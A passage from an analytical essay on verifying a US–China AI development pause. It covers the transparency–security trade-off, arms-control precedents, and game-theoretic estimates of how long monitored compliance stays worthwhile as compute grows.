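Even if verification tools worked perfectly, a state might refuse to let a rival use them. Weapons are expensive, so two states should often prefer to save money by limiting them together, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the usual explanation, each state's fear that the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

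Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than whether the host is complying. A visit that confirms a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to let the inspecting state see enough to deter secret cheating, but not so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. If reassuring one state means endangering the other, no agreement is possible, even though both would be better off with one.

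They turn this into a model in which one state may arm and another may monitor it. This example puts invented numbers into their conditions. The two states dispute something worth 10 in total. A war or arms race would leave the inspecting state with 5 and the inspected state with 3, and destroy the other 2. The inspected state can try to arm in secret at a cost of 0.1, with a 30 per cent chance of success in each period. If it succeeds, it could get 8 from a conflict. Both states value the next period 10 per cent less than the present one.

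Spies alone would detect 20 per cent of attempts to arm. Inspectors catch more, but what they learn also helps the inspecting state in a conflict with its rival.

| Shift for each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Chances of detection at which an agreement works |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61 to 100 per cent |
| 0.1 | 66 to 81 per cent |
| 0.2 | None |

In the last row, deterring cheating takes at least an 84 per cent chance of detection, but the inspecting state would turn on its rival if inspections raised the chance above 51 per cent, so no level of inspection works. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections did not shift the balance of power, some level would always work, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would see a violation at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing.

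Iraq is a severe case of resistance to inspection. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It resisted most strongly when they wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces or the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. He had good reason to fear inspections even with no weapons to hide, because the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

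Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off, inspections would have prevented that war. This may overstate what inspections could have done, since Washington also wanted Saddam gone. But the case shows that refusing inspections is poor evidence of cheating. An American official who saw China turn inspectors away from a data centre couldn't tell whether it was hiding a forbidden training run or an ordinary military secret, and a Chinese official would face the same problem with an American refusal.

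States between the world wars chose which weapons to limit partly by how easily they could count them. Large warships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them, and the great powers agreed to limit them without inspections. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared that these would reveal how few supplies it had, which a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. A country that is behind in AI could similarly resist inspection to hide how far behind it is.

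Coe and Vaynman mention that those governments could have avoided inspections by banning all motorised vehicles, because nobody would then have needed to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. A pause that switches off every data centre has the same advantage and drawback. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma, in which states want to limit costly military competition in a technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses.

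The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hardliners at home have a strong argument only because the other side refuses inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, which summarises her 2026 book, uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. The trade-off is best understood as one obstacle that negotiators have to remove, though removing it won't necessarily produce an agreement.

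### What an AI inspector might learn

Model weights are the most obvious secret that an inspection could expose. Unlike a missile inspector, someone with access to a model's weights could take a full copy and leave the original untouched, so the host might never know. An inspector falsely accused of theft would also struggle to clear their name, because it is extremely difficult to prove that no copy of a file exists. For the country that is ahead, a single careless inspection could give away the whole lead that the agreement was supposed to leave in place.

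Military work adds another kind of secret. If an intelligence agency uses a data centre, its records might reveal what the agency is looking for. Even a list of addresses is sensitive, because a rival could use it to choose which buildings to attack or hack if the agreement collapses. Katzke and Futerman warn that a race could lead to strikes on data centres, which gives planners a reason to keep the addresses secret.

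Inspectors may need to study valuable chip designs that companies such as Nvidia and Huawei guard closely. A chip that reports on its own activity is useful only if the rival believes the report, and the rival would want to know how the chip works before believing it. Examining the finished chip isn't enough, since nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The host, in turn, worries that a monitoring feature designed by a foreign company might contain a backdoor.

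AI seems to be a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's standards. Large data centres are as visible as warships, but the activity inside them is at least as ambiguous as that in an aircraft factory. The same building may hold a company's most valuable product, its customers' private data and the work of an intelligence agency. American data centres mostly belong to private companies and get a lot of press coverage, so inspections there might reveal less new information than inspections in a more closed country. This could lead the two governments to disagree about how intrusive inspections should be, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War.

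### Revealing compliance and little else

The main reply to this argument is that inspectors don't have to see the secrets. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and show a rival only the result. The rival can still verify that the right program ran on the right data.

Harack and colleagues outline two ways to check a rival's compliance with an AI agreement. One uses the confidential computing features that some chips already have, and the other uses recorders and sealed enclosures on the network. Either way, a data centre produces commitments to its data, code and models. The two countries also build and guard a neutral data centre together, and both inspect all its hardware. When the host has to show that a piece of work followed the rules, it sends the encrypted records to the neutral data centre, which checks them against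 the commitments and the rules and reports whether they pass.

The tests may need to stay secret as well, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. Each side would then have to trust the neutral data centre with something the other must not see. The inspected side would be letting a program it can't read examine its most valuable file, and would want a guarantee that the result was only a pass or a fail, with no part of the model hidden in it. Harack and colleagues propose further checks to show that a secret test does what its owner claims, though they accept that these checks may never be perfect.

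Coe and Vaynman see a similar role for a trusted third party, which could inspect everything and reveal only whether the host had complied. But this can fail if a government plants its own agents in the inspection team, as happened in Iraq. A neutral data centre would avoid that problem, but its hardware could have a hidden flaw. Harack and colleagues list whether confidential computing can withstand extremely skilled attackers among the questions that most need research. Until someone answers that question, a country using the data centre couldn't be sure that its model weights were safe from its rival's hackers.

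These methods also don't help with undeclared hardware. If satellites find a suspicious building inside a missile base, someone has to inspect it, and the host again has to choose between reassuring its rival and protecting the base. States could reduce the problem by keeping AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors would see less of those sites. Harack and colleagues also discuss ways to monitor military chips closely while keeping their exact location secret.

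Another option is to accept some gaps. Coe and Vaynman cite the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, which covered reactors and centrifuge plants thoroughly but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that fuller access might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept, and that imperfect monitoring can still support an agreement. An AI treaty could likewise concentrate on commercial data centres. This would be a reasonable bargain if military sites had too few chips to train a leading model and neither country could move its best chips onto a base.

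The reply therefore works best for large, declared, commercial data centres. It doesn't remove the conflict for military or undeclared sites, and even at commercial sites it depends on equipment that the two countries would have to build and test together.

### Missiles, nuclear tests and germs

Governments faced the same difficulty during the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman write that American officials then realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth and radar technology. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of missiles that were still legal.

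The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor, New START, extended inspections to long-range nuclear weapons. Under New START, each country could make up to 18 visits a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened its nose so they could count the warheads. The host could cover the warheads first, which let the inspectors check the number, which the treaty limited, without seeing the shape, which was secret. The two countries made more than 300 visits before the pandemic stopped them in 2020.

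START supports the reply to Coe and Vaynman, since rivals with thousands of nuclear weapons let each other inspect their bases for years. But counting the items a treaty covers is much easier than working out what a hundred thousand chips are doing, and chips, unlike missiles, can be switched to a different purpose overnight.

Good technique also couldn't keep the inspections going once relations broke down, even though nothing had gone wrong with the covers. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that the two governments extended New START for five years in 2021. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

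The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the closest precedent for building AI verification tools together. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The Soviet Union favoured seismometers, which work from far away but give readings that depend on the local rock. The United States favoured burying a cable close to the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it, which indicates the size of the explosion. This method was more intrusive because foreign technicians had to bring their equipment to the test site.

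In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty they had signed sixteen years earlier came into force that December. The rules let the country doing the test block any signals from the measuring cable that might reveal how its bomb worked.

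For the experiment, the two governments had to agree only on what an instrument could measure and what it would reveal, not trust each other's intentions. The United States and China could do something similar with AI before negotiating any limits. Each could attach a jointly built recorder to a small data centre in the other country, run an agreed mixture of permitted and forbidden work on harmless models, and see whether the recorder could distinguish the two. Meanwhile, their security services could try to steal the models. However, the scientists in 1988 measured explosions whose time and place they knew in advance. A successful AI trial would likewise show that inspectors can check declared work, but not that they can find a secret site.

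*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that checking AI development on large numbers of specialised chips need be no harder than what states have already managed, if they prepare. They would need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and an initial inspection system whose gaps they could close quickly once the political will existed. The 1974 treaty suggests why preparation matters, because the two sides spent far longer arguing about measurement than they later needed to test it.

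The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows what can happen without a way to check compliance. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but doesn't provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian medical work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons accident but couldn't inspect the plant. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, didn't admit the military cause until 1992.

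The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't fit neatly with the view that states only sign agreements they can check. Harack and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that the great powers saw little military value in biological weapons. They thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security, not least because they had nuclear weapons to fall back on. Governments might likewise accept an AI agreement without verification if it covered capabilities they could do without. They are unlikely to accept one covering a system that they expect to determine which country leads the world.

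Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also helps explain why the convention never got proper inspections. Vaccine research and weapons research can use the same equipment, so inspectors would have had to look closely at the civilian biotechnology industry and might have exposed its trade secrets. AI companies would object to inspections for the same reason. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits ended within a few years in disputes over reciprocity and access to Russia's military laboratories.

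## How long a pause can last while compute grows

Finding a rival's secret project helps only if a country still has time to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. Gan calculates how long this response window lasts and finds that it shrinks during a pause, even if both countries keep every promise, because both continue to add chips.

### What a leader can do alone

A country that pauses alone lets its rival catch up, though this takes longer than the length of the lead. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leading country. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind, and diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its progress at first. If the leader halts, the follower copies quickly in the early months but gradually runs out of things to copy. It has to finish at the slower speed of its own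 research, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (10.6 per cent in the scenario) and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from research when the leader halts. The more a follower depends on diffusion, the longer a halted leader stays ahead. A catch-up time of 12 months implies that diffusion supplies 58 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead is eight months, 80 per cent if it is six and 94 per cent if it is four.

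Gan takes both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. Its *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Two comparisons by Epoch AI give the estimate of the lead some support. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. According to *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. Both comparisons cover released models, which may not match what each country has in its laboratories. The catch-up time is a judgement, and Gan uses it to infer the importance of diffusion instead of measuring that importance.

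A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace, so the leader stays ahead indefinitely if it keeps about 0.86 per cent of its compute in capability research. If the leader keeps only 0.5 per cent there, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Staying ahead does not necessarily reduce the danger, though. The table gives Gan's estimates of the chance of catastrophe from either country's AI while the follower races.

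| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if the other country carries on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Keeps 5% of compute in capability research and 25% in safety | 41% | 86% |
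| Lets only older models help with AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Caps its estimated risk each month | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies make the world more dangerous than an unrestrained race, even though they make the leader's own AI safer. With no follower, the risk cap would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. But it slows the leader mainly towards the end, when its systems are most capable. This gives the follower, which does less safety research, time to catch up, and two countries then have extremely dangerous systems. Fixed limits on research compute spread the delay over the whole period and do much better.

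Gan's result conflicts with the advice in *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project prefers a risk cap, if competent assessors can run it, because it delays the slowdown until the end, when safety work is most valuable. However, its proposal would let the United States relax the cap if China sped up, whereas Gan tests a fixed cap against a follower that races regardless of what the leader does. His result is therefore a good argument against a fixed cap, but a weaker one against a cap that officials adjust.

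The results in the table's last column are more discouraging. For the main results, Gan assumes that the first country to complete the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists somehow ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening. If it can't, a leader that pauses alone for a year reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

### The price of deterring a breakout

If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 27 per cent, only slightly lower than the 29 per cent from a pause by the leader alone. But a mutual pause can last longer, and Gan estimates that the risk falls to 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36, again if the first country to finish ends the danger. If it doesn't, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a risk of 79 per cent.

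These figures assume that both countries comply. To work out when they would, Gan returns to the example in which a state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a breakout that nobody answers and 1.0 from a race. Suppose that monitors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m findings per month, and that the response window is w months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). If they do find the breakout in time, the other state restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff. Cheating is therefore worth, on average,

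3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

A state prefers to comply if this is no more than 2.5. That requires e^(−mw) to be no more than 1.5/2.2, or

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

The symbol ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for the temptation to break out. Halving the response window doubles the monitoring that deterrence requires.

Restraint with monitoring must also leave both states better off than a race would. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27 for every unit of m. Before subtracting this, mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. Deterring cheating requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so the response window w must be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but the states would prefer to race.

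At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, and monitoring can deter a breakout with only a 32 per cent chance of detecting it in time. A state that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other state catches it, so cheating breaks even when the chance of being caught is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

The other state might not find this very reassuring. If its rival breaks out anyway, the breakout succeeds 68 per cent of the time, and a finding takes about 31 months on average. The rival might break out because it thinks the monitors are worse than they are, or because it values control more than the example assumes. An intelligence agency might start a project without telling its own government. Deterrence doesn't stop cheaters who don't make the calculation, and the victim's safety then depends on detection alone.

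Raising the chance of timely detection at the start of the pause to 90 per cent would take 0.192 findings per month and cost each state 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 that the agreement is worth to it. If each state spent the full 1.5, the chance would be 49 per cent. These figures follow from Gan's formula but depend heavily on his price for monitoring. An agreement that passes both tests can work, but the two governments may still fail to cooperate because mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

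### Why the window shrinks

Neither country develops more capable AI during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the speed of a secret project doubles every year. A follower that breaks out after a year of compliance therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that breaks out at the start. Its catch-up time is only about 28 per cent shorter, mainly because diffusion does not speed up.

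| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In Gan's example, a race is worth 1.0 to each state. The agreement is worth less than that after month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months.

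Inspection rules that work in the first month of a pause can fail later. If an inspector takes ten months to find a project that the follower began on the first day, the leader still has two months to restart before it is overtaken. If the project begins a year into the pause, an inspector who takes just as long will find it more than a month after the follower has overtaken the leader. A treaty could shorten the deadline for detection over time or schedule an earlier end to the pause.

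Gan varies the conditions to see how much the date changes. Each row of the next table differs from the main example in one condition, or sometimes two.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
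| Monitoring costs half as much, but restarting takes two months | 25.4 |
| The follower relies half as much on diffusion and does more research of its own | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never works |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never works |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

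If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a breakout couldn't succeed before the leader restarted as planned. Delay is very damaging because it directly reduces the time available to respond. If a government spends two months debating clear evidence of cheating, the agreement's useful life shrinks by eight months.

The results for similar rivals matter because the American lead may not last. A follower with the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. Between two countries of equal capability, a cheater is ahead as soon as it begins, and monitoring cannot prevent that. An agreement between them is possible only if a cheater needs a substantial lead before it can act decisively. Halving the price of monitoring would help here too, since it reduces the critical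 window to 3.45 months.

A bigger lead would probably give the leader more time to respond but also give the follower more reason to break out. If the leader expects 55 per cent of control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the last month in which the agreement is workable falls from 18.9 to 10.8. Gan doesn't combine the two effects in one calculation.

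Matched safety research lengthens the agreement by making cooperation more valuable. In the main scenario, the follower accumulates safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader. Gan calculates that if the treaty requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, the risk after a 36-month pause falls by about a third. The same reduction raises the value of restraint in the game from 2.5 to 2.6. The states then have slightly less incentive to break out and will pay slightly more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The improvement remains as long as checking the safety work doesn't raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

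### How firm is month 18.9?

Gan presents the date as an illustration, not a prediction of how long a treaty would last. It depends on the numbers put into his equations, including the value of strategic control, which nobody has measured. Changing that value from 4 to 3 makes the agreement work until about month 30, while changing it to 5 makes it work only until about month 14.

The example also assumes milder risks than Gan's own scenario. In that scenario, a race is so dangerous that the leader's threat to respond to a breakout isn't credible at first. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. But by month 10.4 the window is too short, so the agreement works for only about four of the 36 months. In a less dangerous scenario, where full-speed development by one country carries a 25 per cent risk, the benefit of avoiding a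 race is too small to justify the monitoring, and the agreement fails almost at once.

A successful breakout may win the follower only a temporary lead. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader's research is so much faster that once it restarts, it still finishes the transition first, in month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to disable the leader's data centres. If all that matters is who finishes first, the follower has little to gain by cheating in this scenario and the clock measures the wrong thing, though the leader could still be tempted to break out.

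Gan also assumes that every finding is true and that both sides accept it. Real monitors would sometimes mistake a software upgrade for a training run, and a government accused of cheating would deny it whether or not it was guilty. Suppose each month carries a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm that convinces the other side to restart. Over a 36-month pause, the chance that a false alarm ends the agreement would be about 30 per cent. Monitors could require stronger evidence before raising the alarm, but they would then take longer to report a real breakout.

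The cost of monitoring is just as uncertain. It includes money and other resources but not the risk that inspectors will learn the host's secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If that risk raised the total cost per unit from 27 to more than 47, the two states couldn't support an agreement even on its first day. The secure methods that engineers are developing might reduce both kinds of cost, so they could help states keep an agreement longer as well as sign one.

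The growth of compute is easier to check against evidence. Gan's six-month doubling means fourfold growth a year, about as fast as OpenAI's computing power grew in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. The computing power of newly sold chips has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Total capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year covered by Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate, which is also a doubling in just under nine months. A government planning a breakout could draw on many companies' chips, so the industry figure is probably the better guide.

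With a nine-month doubling time and the same lead and catch-up time, the last workable month in Gan's main example moves from 18.9 to about 27. For equal rivals with a decisive lead of 12 months, it moves from 12.4 to 17.1. But chips are also getting better at the work that automated research requires. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, or a doubling every five and a half months. If a breakout relied mainly on AI agents doing research, Gan's assumed growth rate would be about right, or even a little slow.

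The agreement itself might also change compute growth, which Gan doesn't account for. Companies that can't train stronger models may buy fewer chips, or they may buy more to serve customers. The length of the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists hardly affects his result. Doubling it from 18 to 36 months moves the last workable month only from 18.9 to 19.1.

### Promises under shifting power

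Political scientists have studied a similar problem as a cause of war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) considers a state that is strong now but expects its rival to overtake it. The two could avoid a costly fight if the weaker state promised to keep giving the stronger one a large enough share of whatever they dispute. But once the weaker state has become strong, it can get more by breaking the promise, and it certainly will want to if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The stronger state foresees this and goes to war while it still has the advantage, even if neither side misunderstands the other.

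In Gan's pause, no such shift is visible. The leader keeps the same lead, but either country becomes able to break out faster. He concludes that the gap in capability is a poor measure of how much time a country has to respond. An official who checked only whether China had closed the gap could report no change for two years while the time available to respond to a breakout fell by half.

Powell's argument also suggests that a pause might collapse before the date when monitoring stops being worthwhile. If both governments expect the agreement to fail in month 19, neither has much reason to keep complying in month 18, and each may want to stop before the other does. The same reasoning undermines cooperation in a game with a known last round. Gan examines each review date separately and doesn't model a series of renewals, so his date doesn't account for this possible early collapse. He notes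 that renewals could instead make cooperation easier, since a state that cheats today gives up the benefits of future agreements.

Two replies to this theory of war apply here because they concern shifts in power that governments choose. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an argument he made with Alexandre Debs that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, not ordinary economic growth. If rivals could see the investment perfectly, they would threaten to attack before it paid off, and the threat would deter the state from investing. War therefore requires uncertainty about the investment. With AI, rivals can see some of the investment but can't be sure how it is used. A new data centre is hard to hide, but its owner can switch it to forbidden work without changing how it looks from outside.

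Chadefaux (2011) shows in *Bargaining over power* that, in a model where both sides are fully informed, shifts in power never lead to war if countries can negotiate over what makes them powerful. States have done this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. The equivalent in AI would be an agreement to limit the growth of compute as well as its use. If neither country added chips during the pause, the response window in Gan's model would stay at 12 months or more, and monitoring would never become unaffordable for the reason he gives. But customers use the same chips, so the two countries would give up a great deal of economic growth to keep their agreement stable.

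### The five-year pause in Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a long pause, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), lets compute grow. It is a scenario of what its authors think governments should do, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They limit software improvements while building far more compute, pause in 2035 with AI at about the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

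The United States and China would both record where their chips are, open their research to inspection, and publish it. Because the research would be public, China would catch up in algorithms as well as compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that the United States would have about ten times as much compute as China before the deal but less than twice as much by 2040. Gan's results for equal rivals therefore fit the later years of the plan better than his main example does.

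Chips would accumulate more slowly during the pause itself than they do today. According to Forethought, the plan has compute growing by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 each year from 2034 to 2040, which means a doubling every 12 to 36 months. Gan's formula for equal rivals, with a decisive lead of 12 months, gives these results for a 60-month pause:

| Compute doubles every | Last month in which the agreement works |
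|---|---|
| 12 months | 21.9 |
| 18 months | 31.4 |
| 36 months | 60.2 |

The pause passes the test only at the plan's slowest rate of compute growth, and by less than a week. Cheaper monitoring or a longer decisive lead would help it pass.

However, the table is too optimistic because Gan starts his pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A starts its five-year pause when AI matches the best experts. In Gan's model, these more advanced systems do research ten times as fast with the same compute. The countries would also have built up far more compute by then. Forethought calculates that total compute would be about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken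 a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

With a response window of two weeks, an agreement would be worthwhile only if monitoring cost about a fourteenth of what Gan assumes. This might be possible, because his price is invented and Plan A relies on devices that monitor data centres continuously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the first set of monitoring equipment would cost less than $10bn and that later equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A recorder that reports within hours could reveal a breakout that takes weeks before it is complete. Getting governments to act on the report may be harder, since a delay of even a few days could be too long.

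A small hidden project is a less urgent danger. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Gan's model instead lets a cheating country put its usual half of all compute into secret research. If the country could use only a hidden 1.5 per cent, his square-root rule implies that its own research would run at about a sixth of the speed. The project would also not speed up much over time if inspectors tracked every new chip. His timeline therefore applies mainly to a country that takes over its declared data centres, openly or by defeating the monitors. Such a breakout would be much faster than a hidden project, but also much easier to detect.

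Plan A tries to deter either country from breaking the agreement by letting each destroy the compute the other has built since the deal. The United States would put its new data centres in countries such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in countries such as Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them an encrypted signal. If either country broke the agreement, both would lose their new data centres and return to roughly the compute they had before the deal. Kokotajlo describes this as making progress reversible, so that a failed deal doesn't lead to a faster race than no deal would have.

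Forethought doubts that the threat would be credible. Suppose the United States cheats. China can destroy the American data centres, expecting to lose its own in return, or it can keep its own and race. If it retaliates, its compute falls from about half of America's to a tenth, because each country would have only its old chips left. The United States could also have copied its new models to safety before the attack. In Gan's terms, a threat deters only if carrying it out is better than the alternative when the time comes, and here China could well prefer to race. It would retaliate only if it feared an intelligence explosion enough to accept a worse position to prevent one. The damage would extend well beyond AI companies, since Forethought expects that both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, or the cheater could quickly rebuild.

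Political change also makes a long pause harder to sustain. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START expired in 2026 and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and cites this as a reason to finish the hard safety work within a decade or two. But if that work fails, 80,000 Hours reports, the pause under Plan A could continue indefinitely, until researchers know how to make AI reliably share human goals. It also reports that the plan's authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. An indefinite pause would eventually fail Gan's test at any positive rate of compute growth, unless monitoring kept getting cheaper or cooperation kept getting more valuable.

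Forethought suggests limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, which is close to what Chadefaux's model implies. The two countries would stop building chip factories and data centres, so if the agreement broke down, the race that followed would be slower. One drawback is that new software, unlike a data centre, can leak to secret projects. Another is that researchers may find it safer to make AI more capable by running larger versions of systems they can already read and check. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but it favours starting with limits on hardware because they are easier to reverse. Governments could build more compute later if they needed it, but to reduce compute that had already piled up, they would have to persuade its owners to destroy it.

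## Terms that can make compliance pay

Slower growth in compute would give both countries more time to respond to a breakout, but each would still need a reason not to attempt one. In Gan's example, a state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 3.2 from a breakout that nobody responds to. The terms of an agreement have to close that 0.7 gap by making restraint worth more or a breakout worth less.

### The threat to race again

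The least burdensome term is a right to leave. Each state holds back as long as the other does, and resumes racing if the other cheats. This gives both a reason to comply, provided that each believes the other would respond to cheating by racing again.

Fudenberg and Koh work out when rivals should believe a threat to race. Their players are firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Both firms keep their capabilities level with safety until one of them speeds up, and then both race permanently, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. The threat is credible as long as the risk of disaster isn't too high, because a firm whose rival is racing loses more profit by holding back than it gains in safety. Restraint can then last if and only if both firms prefer it to a permanent race.

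That result assumes that rivals see each other's progress immediately. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a lead that lasts even after its rival starts racing too. The table applies the model's formulas to invented numbers. In it, racing raises a firm's own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, safety advances half as fast as a racing firm does, and firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year.

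| Annual risk of disaster once capability is ahead of safety | Longest hidden period at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Restraint never lasts |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7.5% | 32 months |
| 9% | 73 months |
| 10% or more | Any length |

At 10 per cent or more, a firm would hold back even if its rival never retaliated. At 6 per cent, it would hold back only if retaliation came within a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the hidden period by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work.

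The race in the model never ends, so a victim of cheating always has time to punish the cheater. But a state whose breakout gave it a decisive advantage would not have to fear punishment. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, the threat of punishment also fails at first, because joining the race would be too risky for the victim. Reciprocity is therefore most useful while AGI is still some way off. It also requires each side to remain able to race. If the United States dismantled its best data centres, China would have less to fear from breaking its promise.

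### Sharing technology with the laggard

A country that is far behind has a related problem, because nobody is very afraid of its return to the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain that could preserve such a country's threat to return. They name it after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

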